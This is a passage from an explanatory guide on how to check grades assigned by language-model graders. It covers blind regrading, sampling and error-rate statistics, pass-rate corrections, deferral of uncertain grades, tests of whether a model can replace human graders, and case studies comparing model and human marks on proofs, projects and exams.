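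Although participants put in less effort, they did not follow the AI enough. Whenever its estimate was above 69% or below 33%, they would have been right more often by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true.

This seems to conflict with the Greek experiment, where teachers trusted the AI too much, but both results could come from people giving some weight to the AI and some to their own view. Every AI score in the Greek experiment was wrong, so any weight on it was too much. When the AI is usually right, as in the fact-checking experiment, the same habit leads people to reject good advice. An experiment that includes only wrong scores will therefore make checkers look too trusting, and one that measures only overall accuracy can make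 them look too sceptical. Judging a check on grades requires knowing both how many wrong grades people correct and how many correct grades they spoil, as in the study of TC-MAG.

How much human judgment adds also depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Their estimate is for simple factual statements, and people may add more when a grade depends on how a teacher interprets a rubric.

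### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The most direct way to prevent an automated score from influencing a checker is a blind regrade, in which a person grades the answer without seeing the score or its justification. Two of the CoGrader participants similarly recommended reading a summary of the report and forming an impression before looking at the AI's scores. CoGrader's AI also writes the summary, so the impression would not be fully independent.

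FeedbackWriter's teaching assistants said that they made their own judgment before looking at the AI's. But the system showed its judgment from the start, so it may have influenced them without their realizing it. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment on models, GPT-4.1 corrected nearly twice as many wrong labels when it could not see them. This suggests that hiding the earlier verdict can make a large difference, although people may respond differently.

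In another experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer each puzzle alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation. The students could change their answer after seeing each one.

| Stage | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

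Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read its explanation, which didn't improve accuracy further. A checker who feels surer after reading a justification is therefore not necessarily more likely to be right. When the AI's answer conflicted with a student's first answer, students switched 82% of the time at the lowest level of confidence in that first answer and 36% of the time at the highest. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect a checker who has good reason to be confident from an AI's mistake, but it also makes a mistaken checker harder to correct. Every student answered alone first, so the experiment can't show whether that order produced better results than seeing the AI's answer immediately.

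Hiding the AI's view also removes information that might have helped. In a second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who judged every statement were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's estimate and 68.9% without it. The gap nearly disappeared when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged only the rest. Overall accuracy was then 74.9% with the estimate shown and 74.7% without it. An uncertain estimate contains little information, so people lose little by not seeing it. This is a good argument for a blind regrade in cases the model is unsure about.

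A checker can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by recording a blind grade first and then reading the model's score and justification. The blind grade is independent evidence about whether the model was right. If the two grades differ, the justification may reveal something the checker overlooked, as FeedbackWriter's assistants said the AI sometimes did. The checker should keep the original grade on record even after changing their mind, because the revised grade is no longer independent of the model. This method takes at least as long as grading the answer from scratch, so it suits a sample better than a full set of grades.

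## How to choose which grades to check and what a check can prove

Someone with time to check 100 out of 10,000 grades can either estimate how many of the 10,000 are wrong or try to find and fix as many wrong ones as possible. For an estimate, the checker needs to regrade a random sample without seeing the model's scores, because seeing them influences the checker. Fixing errors works better when the checker picks grades that are likely to be wrong and sees the model's reasons and the passages they are based on.

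Random samples and samples of disputed grades can give very different results. For *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), researchers labelled 300 replies to factual questions without seeing how a grading model had judged them. On 240 replies drawn at random from one part of the experiment, the model matched their labels 97.1% of the time. On 60 replies where the model had disagreed with a simple text-matching program, it matched them 86.7% of the time. Anyone who took the disputed replies as typical would put the error rate at 13.3% instead of 2.9%. Pooling all 300 gives 5%, but that figure depends on how many disputed replies the researchers included.

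### What a random sample can show

Suppose a check of 100 random grades finds eight errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The interval's width depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the batch size, unless the sample is a large part of the batch. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks. If 400 checks found 32 errors, the interval would be about 6% to 11%.

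If a check of 100 randomly chosen grades finds no errors, the error rate across all grades could plausibly still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a batch of 10,000 would contain about 300 wrong grades. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of grades checked gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

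Arawjo (2026) gives a similar warning in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Statistical software may treat a grader with perfect agreement on 30 items as flawless, even though its error rate could be about 10% by the shortcut. As a stopgap, he suggests adding two invented items to the sample, one that the model scored slightly too high and one slightly too low.

Small samples also don't reliably reveal that a problem exists. The table assumes that 20 of 1,000 grades are wrong. The last column also assumes that reviewers notice 57% of the wrong grades they see, the rate for the Singapore teachers who saw a high-confidence label and a step-by-step explanation.

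| Grades checked | Chance that at least one is wrong | Chance that a reviewer notices one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 140 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

A disagreement may be the human's mistake, as the example of the two teachers showed. Someone therefore has to settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing which grade came from the model.

### Looking where errors are likely

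A second grading model is a cheap way to find suspicious grades. For example, if its grades differ from the first model's in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, a person can check 50 random grades from the 1,000 that differ and 50 from the 9,000 that match.

| Second model | Grades in the batch | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 1,000 | 50 | 15 (30%) | 300 |
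| Agrees | 9,000 | 50 | 1 (2%) | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 16 | 480 |

The checker found 16 errors in 100 grades, but the error rate isn't 16%, because half of the checks went to a group that makes up only a tenth of the batch. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives the right estimate:

error rate = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

This is stratified sampling. It works only if the checker picks at random within each group and checks some grades from every group. A checker who looked only at disagreements would learn nothing about the other 9,000 grades, which here contain more than a third of the errors. Two models often make the same mistake, as the *GuessArena* figures showed, so their agreement doesn't prove that a grade is correct.

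The best way to divide 100 checks depends on their purpose. To find errors, the checker should use all of them on disagreements, which would turn up about 30 wrong grades, compared with about five in a random sample. To estimate the error rate, the checker should use about 27 on disagreements and 73 on agreements, because agreements are the larger group and contribute most of the uncertainty. The one error found among the agreements is compatible with an error rate in that group anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. Even the best division lowers the standard error only modestly, from 2.1 percentage points with a simple random sample to 1.7.

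An examiner can also choose the groups based on where mistakes would matter most. For example, they might check a larger share of grades near the pass mark and then weight the results in the same way.

### Checking each criterion

A total can be correct even when the scores on individual criteria are wrong. The student in the ice example deserved 1 point for calling ice "lighter", 1 for saying that water expands and 0 for the general rule about floating. Suppose a model gives 2 points for "lighter" and 0 for the expansion. The total is still 2, so someone who compares only totals will see no error. The same mistakes will make the total wrong for a student who makes only one of the two statements.

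Checking each criterion separately also shows what to fix. Suppose a person checks 100 answers on ten yes-or-no criteria and finds 40 wrong verdicts out of 1,000. If 30 of the 40 errors are on one criterion, the model gets that criterion wrong 30% of the time and the other nine only about 1% of the time, a difference that the overall error rate of 4% hides. Rewording one line of the rubric might prevent most of the errors. The person then has to confirm the improvement on a fresh sample, since the new wording may fit the checked answers better than the rest.

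Those 1,000 verdicts are worth less than 1,000 independent checks. A model that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong at once, so errors come in clusters. A standard formula estimates the loss:

effective number of checks = number of verdicts / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of criteria per answer, and r is the correlation between errors on the same answer. With ten criteria and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 verdicts provide as much information as about 357 independent ones. The 95% interval for the error rate is then about 2% to 7%, instead of the 3% to 5% found by treating the verdicts as independent.

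Software can also estimate the uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the checked data, a method called the bootstrap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises resampling at the level that matches the design. In this example, the software would draw whole answers, each with all its verdicts. If the same students each wrote several answers, it would draw students, each with all their answers and verdicts.

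### Correcting a pass rate

A human-graded sample can also correct a model's overall results without anyone fixing the individual grades. The correction uses two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the model passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. The model's pass rate includes the good answers it passed and the bad ones it should have failed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

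Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 60% of answers. The corrected rate is 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 533 are good, and the model passes 507 of them. It also passes 93 of the 467 bad ones, for a total of 600.

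Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to grading models. The paper also calculates an interval that allows for error in the sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited human-graded sample. If the specificity of 0.80 comes from only 50 bad answers, its 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.89, and the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 44% to 58%.

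In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. But the example assumes a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 30%, which together imply a true pass rate of zero, so the interval is narrower because it is cut off at zero. At an observed rate of 70%, with the same accuracy and the labels split evenly between good and bad answers, their formula gives a width of about 17 points.

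It can help to check unequal numbers of answers that people judge good and bad. For the model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, their rule calls for about four bad answers for every three good ones, because the model makes more mistakes on bad answers. If people instead check 50 answers that the model passed and 50 that it failed, the share they confirm in each group is not the model's sensitivity or specificity, and using it in the formula gives a wrong result.

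When a grading model is weak, people would do better to estimate the pass rate from their own grades alone. The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before correcting the model's pass rate can be more precise than using the human grades alone. None of the models they tested reached the required accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

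The correction also fails if the model's accuracy changes between the human-graded sample and the new answers. For example, if specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70 with a new class while the true pass rate stays at 53%, the model will pass about 65% of answers, and correcting with the old figures will give 60%. A change in the share of good answers alone doesn't cause this error, because the formula accounts for it.

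Reusing a sample of human-checked grades is especially risky when comparing two groups. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's, where 1 is no better than guessing. Correcting both results with human labels for only one model's answers produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. The same could happen to a school that checks grades in one class and applies the correction to another.

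### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general correction that also works for scores on a scale. It adds the average human correction in a random sample to the model's average over the whole batch:

estimate = average model score (all answers) + average of (human score − model score) (sample)

If a model gives 1,000 essays an average of 3.9 points, and people grade a random 50 of them 0.3 points lower on average than the model did, the estimated average human grade for all 1,000 is 3.6. This estimate works even if the model is biased, as long as the size of the bias can be estimated from the sample.

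The gain in precision comes from measuring the difference between the human and model scores, which usually varies less than the scores themselves. Suppose essay scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. An average based only on the 50 human scores would be uncertain by about 0.28 points in either direction. Combining them with the model's scores reduces this to about 0.15. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the model's scores get, down to zero if they don't improve the estimate.

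Arawjo gives a formula for how many human grades the combination is worth:

effective human grades = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human-graded answers, N is the size of the batch, and ρ is the correlation between human and model scores. If ρ² is 0.4, combining 50 human grades with model scores for a batch of 1,000 gives an estimate about as precise as 81 human grades alone would. His simulations suggest that the method is worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher and of little use when it is below 0.2. He recommends at least 30 human grades for each group and treats 15 as the minimum.

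*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two corrections on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 votes). PPI++ gave much narrower 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate, 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity and specificity formula. But the human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. The graders saved no human work because they often disagreed with the voters.

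Both methods need care in choosing the human-graded answers. Prediction-powered inference normally requires a random sample from the batch it corrects. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that let people choose the next item to grade based on earlier results, but these must account for how people chose. Answers used to improve the prompt can't also serve as the sample, because the model will look more accurate on them than it is on other answers.

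Arawjo shows with real data that model scores can need correction even when they agree well with human scores. Six models graded 860 essays by students learning English, and he averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores, which researchers often call "substantial" agreement. But the uncorrected model scores showed significant differences in essay quality between the four topics (p = 0.0002). Human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected model scores (p = 0.31).

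The models scored one topic about 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low. Errors of that size barely affect agreement on individual essays, but they don't average out across hundreds of essays on the same topic. Anyone who uses a grading model to compare schools, courses or chatbots faces the same problem.

### Sending uncertain grades to a person

Neither correction changes any student's grade, but deferral does, because a person grades the answers that the model is unsure about. Deferral depends on *calibrated* confidence, which *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) defines by example: 80% of the grades with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

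Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, measured confidence by having Qwen 2.5 72B grade each school science answer ten times. The system gave a grade only if enough runs agreed. The table shows their results for a loose and a strict cut-off, converted to numbers per 1,000 answers.

| Grading scheme | Cut-off | Sent to people | Graded by the model | Wrong among the model's grades |
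|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Loose | 18 | 982 | 222 |
| Correct or incorrect | Strict | 144 | 856 | 162 |
| Five labels | Loose | 72 | 928 | 378 |
| Five labels | Strict | 460 | 540 | 194 |

With two labels, the strict cut-off sent another 126 answers to people, and the model had graded about 60 of those wrongly. Disagreement between runs was therefore a useful warning, but all ten runs agreed on 162 wrong grades. Accuracy on the grades left to the model rose only from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five labels, people had to grade almost half of the answers, and more than a third of the remaining grades were wrong. The model, Qwen 2.5, is old, and a better one would make fewer mistakes.

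A strict cut-off doesn't guarantee accurate grades, so people should grade a sample of answers before choosing one. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier systems that chose their cut-offs this way to limit errors. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a version with a statistical guarantee, for models that choose the better of two texts. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people. The procedure starts with a very high cut-off and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the model disagreed with people on the sample and calculates the highest disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. For a 90% target, it stops before this upper limit exceeds 10%.

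For example, if 200 sample pairs lie above a cut-off and the model got 12 of them wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the cut-off is acceptable. With 17 wrong, the observed error rate is 8.5%, but the upper limit is nearly 12%, so the cut-off is not acceptable.

The margin for chance makes a large difference to how often the target is met. Jung and colleagues used 500 human-labelled pairs of summaries to set the cut-offs and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method started with cheap models and passed uncertain pairs to stronger ones. It covered 55.7% of the pairs and met the 90% target in 90.8% of splits. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. Picking the cut-off at which GPT-4's observed error rate fell below 10%, with no margin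 for chance, met the target in 47.5%.

GPT-4 was overconfident when grading chatbot answers. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 22 percentage points, whether the researchers used its internal probabilities or asked it to state a number. They reduced the gap to 9.5 points by running the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and using the level of agreement between runs as the confidence. Much of the improvement may have come from varying the prompt, since examples with random labels also reduced the gap, to 11.3 points.

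Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average. A 90% target allows 10% of the confident grades to be wrong, and those errors could all fall on one type of answer or one group of students. The guarantee also no longer holds if new answers differ from the ones used to set the cut-off. Nobody would normally recheck the confident grades, so a random sample of them should be regraded blind. The results from that sample and from the deferred answers can then be weighted like the two groups in the stratified example.

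### Testing whether a model can replace a human grader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace one of several human graders. The test requires at least three people to grade the same 50 to 100 answers.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the model agree with the remaining people. Suppose three teachers score an answer 3, 4 and 5, and the model scores it 4. When the test leaves out the teacher who gave a 3, the model's score is closer than that teacher's to the remaining scores of 4 and 5. The test repeats this for every answer and counts how often the model and the teacher each did at least as well as the other. It then does the same for the other teachers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the teachers.

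The model can "beat" a human grader despite a lower score, because the test gives it an allowance for being cheaper. The allowance is 20 percentage points when the human graders are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers. Suppose the model did at least as well as an expert on 70% of answers, and the expert did at least as well as the model on 75%. The model could still count as the winner if a statistical test showed that the gap was smaller than 20 points.

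Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using ten datasets. With a simple prompt, no model passed the test for rating summaries or for comparing chatbot conversations. Adding four graded examples to the prompt let two models pass for summaries. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse.

An overall pass could also hide a weak criterion. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six human graders on images of skin lesions when the test combined five features. When the researchers tested each feature separately, every model passed the test for colour but did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A clinic that relied on the overall result could end up using the model to judge shape.

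*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people grade every answer, which large projects often can't meet. The test takes three human grades for each answer and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of them with the model's grade and measures agreement again. The model passes if disagreement, meaning 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. For example, if the human grades have an alpha of 0.60, alpha must reliably stay above 0.56 when the model's grade is included.

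In tests with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of 201 model-dataset combinations when they reasoned step by step and in 37.3% when they didn't. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the pass rate to 47.3%, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. About 100 answers were often enough to reach a decision.

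One dataset, a set of images, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked out accurate models. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

A pass means little when the human graders barely agree with one another. In simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also simulated two groups of graders with different standards, and a model that followed only the larger group's standard usually passed. If both standards matter, they recommend running the test separately for each group.

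## Reports from benchmarks, courses and public examinations

Some people who run benchmarks, courses or examinations use language models for grading and publish the results. Their reports can reveal failures under real conditions that nobody set out to study. They seldom show which choice caused a result, because the rubric, prompt, model and human graders all differ between reports. They do show that no general correction, such as adding a few points to every grade, would work, because some models graded far more harshly than people did, others graded more generously, and one model can do both on different exams.

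### Rubric wording for olympiad proofs

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT test models on new mathematics problems through a platform called MathArena. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains how they graded models' proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several reference solutions, a method the researchers took from Ma and colleagues. Under some drafts, small variations on a valid approach would earn no credit, so the researchers rewrote most of the rubrics by hand.

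The rewritten rubrics still had small problems of phrasing. When the researchers compared their grades with the models', they found that these problems had often misled the models and were a major source of disagreement. They inferred this from the disagreements and didn't test alternative wordings, so they can't say how many points the flaws account for. But they were experts who had already revised the rubrics once, so reading a rubric over is evidently not enough to find the phrases that a model will misread. A trial on a few proofs with human grades would probably find more of them.

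Three models graded every proof. If their scores were close, the software kept the lowest, because the researchers had found that models graded too generously. Otherwise, each model received all three evaluations and graded again, and the software kept the lowest of the new scores. People then reviewed every proof. The table shows the share of the available points that each grader gave.

| Grader | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
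|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Panel of three models | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

Gemini and Claude graded worse proofs more generously. Each model attempted each problem four times, so Claude's proofs could earn 168 points in total. The reviewers gave them 79 and Gemini gave them 111. Ma and colleagues saw o3 inflate the scores of bad proofs when it had no marking scheme, but Gemini did so with a detailed one. GPT-5.4 on its own matched the reviewers' totals as well as the panel did.

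However, the reviewers read the models' explanations while they graded, to save time, so their scores were not blind regrades. Many proofs for the two geometry problems ran to pages of algebra, and for these the reviewers assumed that the three models had together found every error. They mainly checked that similar errors received similar deductions, so an error that all three models missed would have gone unpenalized in the final grade. This procedure may explain some of the close match between the panel's scores and the reviewers'.

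Another MathArena test avoids most of these difficulties by giving the grader an easier question. The researchers ask a model to prove a statement they know is false. The grader only has to decide whether the model claims to have proved it, since any such proof must be wrong. After extensive manual checks, the researchers found this grader almost perfectly accurate.

They also found that "think step by step", a phrase commonly recommended for prompts, made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early on mathematics problems. Its results improved significantly when they removed the phrase. The model was solving problems in these tests, but the phrase could have the same effect in a grading prompt.

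### An audit of scores and explanations

Most checks of a grading model compare its scores with human scores and ignore its explanations. Two financial experts examined both the scores and the explanations for *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that write financial research. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B grade parts of the benchmark, and the experts read 11,400 of these models' gradings, each alongside the question, the reference answer, the answer being graded and the rubric.

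The experts marked a grading as invalid if it had a serious fault, such as a score that did not follow the rubric, an explanation that criticized a flaw the answer did not have, a preference for fluent writing over substance, or an explanation too vague to justify the score.

| Task | Gradings | Invalid, first expert | Invalid, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and correcting errors in a text | 6,840 | 7.2% | 6.8% |
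| Writing an analysis | 4,560 | 13.1% | 14.8% |

Invalid gradings were about twice as common for the analyses, where the rubric covers qualities such as causal depth and balance. The true rate of wrong scores may be higher for both tasks, because the experts saw each score before judging it and passed any grading that was broadly consistent with the rubric. An expert who graded the same answer blind might have given a different score and still found the model's score reasonable.

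Zhu and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 and 0.76 as support for automated grading. These figures measure how well the two experts agreed on which gradings were invalid, not how well the models agreed with the experts. Kappa would be 1 even if half of the gradings were invalid, as long as both experts picked out the same half. The 0.79 also appears to be a miscalculation, since the counts in the paper give 0.68.

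### Models that are harsher than experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. For each research goal, another model extracted a ten-item rubric from a published paper. Machine-learning experts, three per goal, assessed plans for 100 goals, and three grading models judged the same rubric items. The table shows how often each grading model agreed with the experts' majority verdict on plans written before the training.

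| Grading model | Experts said "met" | Experts said "not met" | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4% | 90.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2% | 97.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.1% | 97.7% | 38.9% |

The figures imply that the experts judged about 78% of the items to be met. A grader that ticked every item without reading the plan would therefore have agreed with the experts more often than any of the three models did.

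Much of this gap may come from the scoring rule. The models had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific, well justified and cheap enough. An item counted as met only if the model found no violations. If a model had a 10% chance of finding a violation of each guideline, independently of the others, an item would pass all seven less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Both standards are defensible, but they will produce different scores.

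The smaller model that graded plans during training was too lenient at first, so Goel and colleagues made it stricter by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses before judging the items. This brought its grading closer to Claude 4 Sonnet's, their stand-in for human judgment. But when the experts gave their verdicts at the end of the project, Claude was much stricter than they were, so the instruction may have moved the smaller grader away from human judgment.

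The grades were still useful for comparing two models. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the three grading models also gave those plans higher average scores.

Strictness was a similar problem in a proof-based university course. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared how a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a grader built on the older model o3-mini marked 30 students' answers to a difficult five-part question. Each chose a rubric level for every part. The two assistants agreed on the quality of the solutions 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63%.

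The gap in agreement was widest on the last part, which built on the earlier ones. On that part, the assistants agreed on 28 of the 30 answers, while the model agreed with each of them on only ten. When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real error but treated it as more serious than they did. It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor. A rubric could state the rule about skipped steps, but it is harder to write down how serious each possible error is.

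A person who judged the model by its comments would have overestimated how well it graded. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other assistants to rank anonymous feedback on the same answers. In the 81 cases where both original assistants had written a comment, the participants ranked the model's comment first 28 times, the graduate's 25 times and the undergraduate's 15 times. In the other 13 cases, they preferred to write their own. They valued the model's detail when an answer had major errors but found it excessive when the answer was correct.

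### Errors of up to 48 points

The largest gap between models and human graders comes from a course in which third-year statistics students find data, analyse it and write a paper. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models grade student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison covers 22 rubric items worth 100 points. Each model graded 56 projects, except Claude Haiku 4.5, which graded 50.

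| Grading model | Average error | Average difference from the assistants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.3 | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27.7 | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.0 | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |

All seven models marked more harshly than the assistants. GPT-6 Sol's average error equals its average shortfall, so it almost never gave a project a higher mark than the assistant had. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks but were 41 points lower on average. Haiku's average mark was closest to theirs, but its correlation was the lowest. Opus would be the best choice for ranking the projects, but using its marks directly would fail many students whom the assistants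 had passed.

The assistants' marks may reflect allowances for beginners that the rubric does not mention. The models also graded these projects without a record of whether the code ran, though they had one in Alexander's other tests. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

In one of those other tests, Alexander made seven copies of a model-written project and planted a different error in each. The grading prompt required the models to cite specific files, headings or passages for every score. These are the average marks from the seven graders, which each graded every copy three times.

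| Planted error | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The code invents data that the paper describes as downloaded | 14% |
| The model lacks an adjustment that the paper describes | 90% |
| The headline result is wrong | 92% |
| The tests check nothing | 92% |
| The paper names the wrong data source | 93% |
| The paper claims a causal effect but estimates an association | 93% |
| A reference to a table does not work | 95% |

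Only the invented data changed the scores much, because the prompt said that a project with simulated data should get zero. Six models applied that rule every time, while Haiku gave the project full marks. Other errors could lose a paper only the points for the items they affected, so a paper with a false main finding still got 92%.

A checker who looked for unusually low marks would not find these errors. When a grader marked the same project again, its score changed by almost 4 points on average, and most of the planted errors lowered the score by less than that. Alexander compared only the marks, so some graders may have described an error in their comments but taken off very little for it. The rubric has to list any error that should make a project fail.

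### One instruction on two exams

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt while keeping the same real exam answers, so they could test causes more directly. A computer-vision exam at a Saudi university had 570 students and a maximum of 35 points, and a machine-learning exam had 1,038 students and a maximum of about 65. Two people had graded every submission independently.

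The ordinary prompt described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The harsh version instructed it to give the lowest score it could defend for faulty work and included the line "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The table shows the average error, in points, compared with the average of the two human grades.

| Grading model | Vision, ordinary | Vision, harsh | Machine learning, ordinary | Machine learning, harsh |
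|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |

The two human graders differed from each other by 2.61 points on the vision exam and 5.13 on the other. An error below those figures does not prove that a model is better than a person, because an average of two grades is less noisy than either grade alone. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also compared the model with each grader separately:

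d = ½(|model − A| + |model − B|) − |A − B|

Suppose graders A and B give 24 and 28 points and the model gives 27. The model is 3 points from A and 1 from B, an average of 2, while A and B are 4 apart. The difference, d, is 2 − 4 = −2, so the model is closer to the two graders, on average, than they are to each other. On the vision exam, the average d was −0.54 for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, and +1.13 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 was statistically indistinguishable from a human grader.

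The harsh prompt did much more damage to open-weight models. On the vision exam, 14 of 17 had an average error of at least 8 points out of 35. Three of these gave almost no points, with average scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.56. On the machine-learning exam, the prompt made ten models worse and seven better. With the ordinary prompt, 15 of the 17 had been too generous on that exam, so the extra harshness cancelled some of the error. An instructor who tested the harsh prompt only on the machine-learning exam, with one of the seven models that improved, would have concluded that it improves grading.

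Replacing "harsh" with "fair" in the prompt, while keeping the two instructions about withholding credit, changed the error by only about 1 to 2 points in the five models tested, so the tone was not the problem. The ban on partial credit, used alone, made two of three models stop grading altogether. The ban contradicts the rubric, which gives points for partly correct work, but someone adding it might not notice.

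A checker could have seen some of the mistakes by reading the explanations. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two runs in which models gave many zeros. In 20% of the zeroed submissions in one run and 43% in the other, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had earned. A program that compared the listed points with the final score could find these cases, but it would miss the rest, where the explanation listed no partial credit.

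Habibullah and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt for Gemini Flash-Lite on the vision exam. Without the reference solution, the model went from 1.78 points too strict to 3.30 points too generous, and its average error rose by about 0.8. Removing either the general guidelines or the point-by-point breakdown changed the error by at most 0.12, but the rest of the rubric stayed in the prompt. Turning on reasoning closed about three quarters of the gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash.

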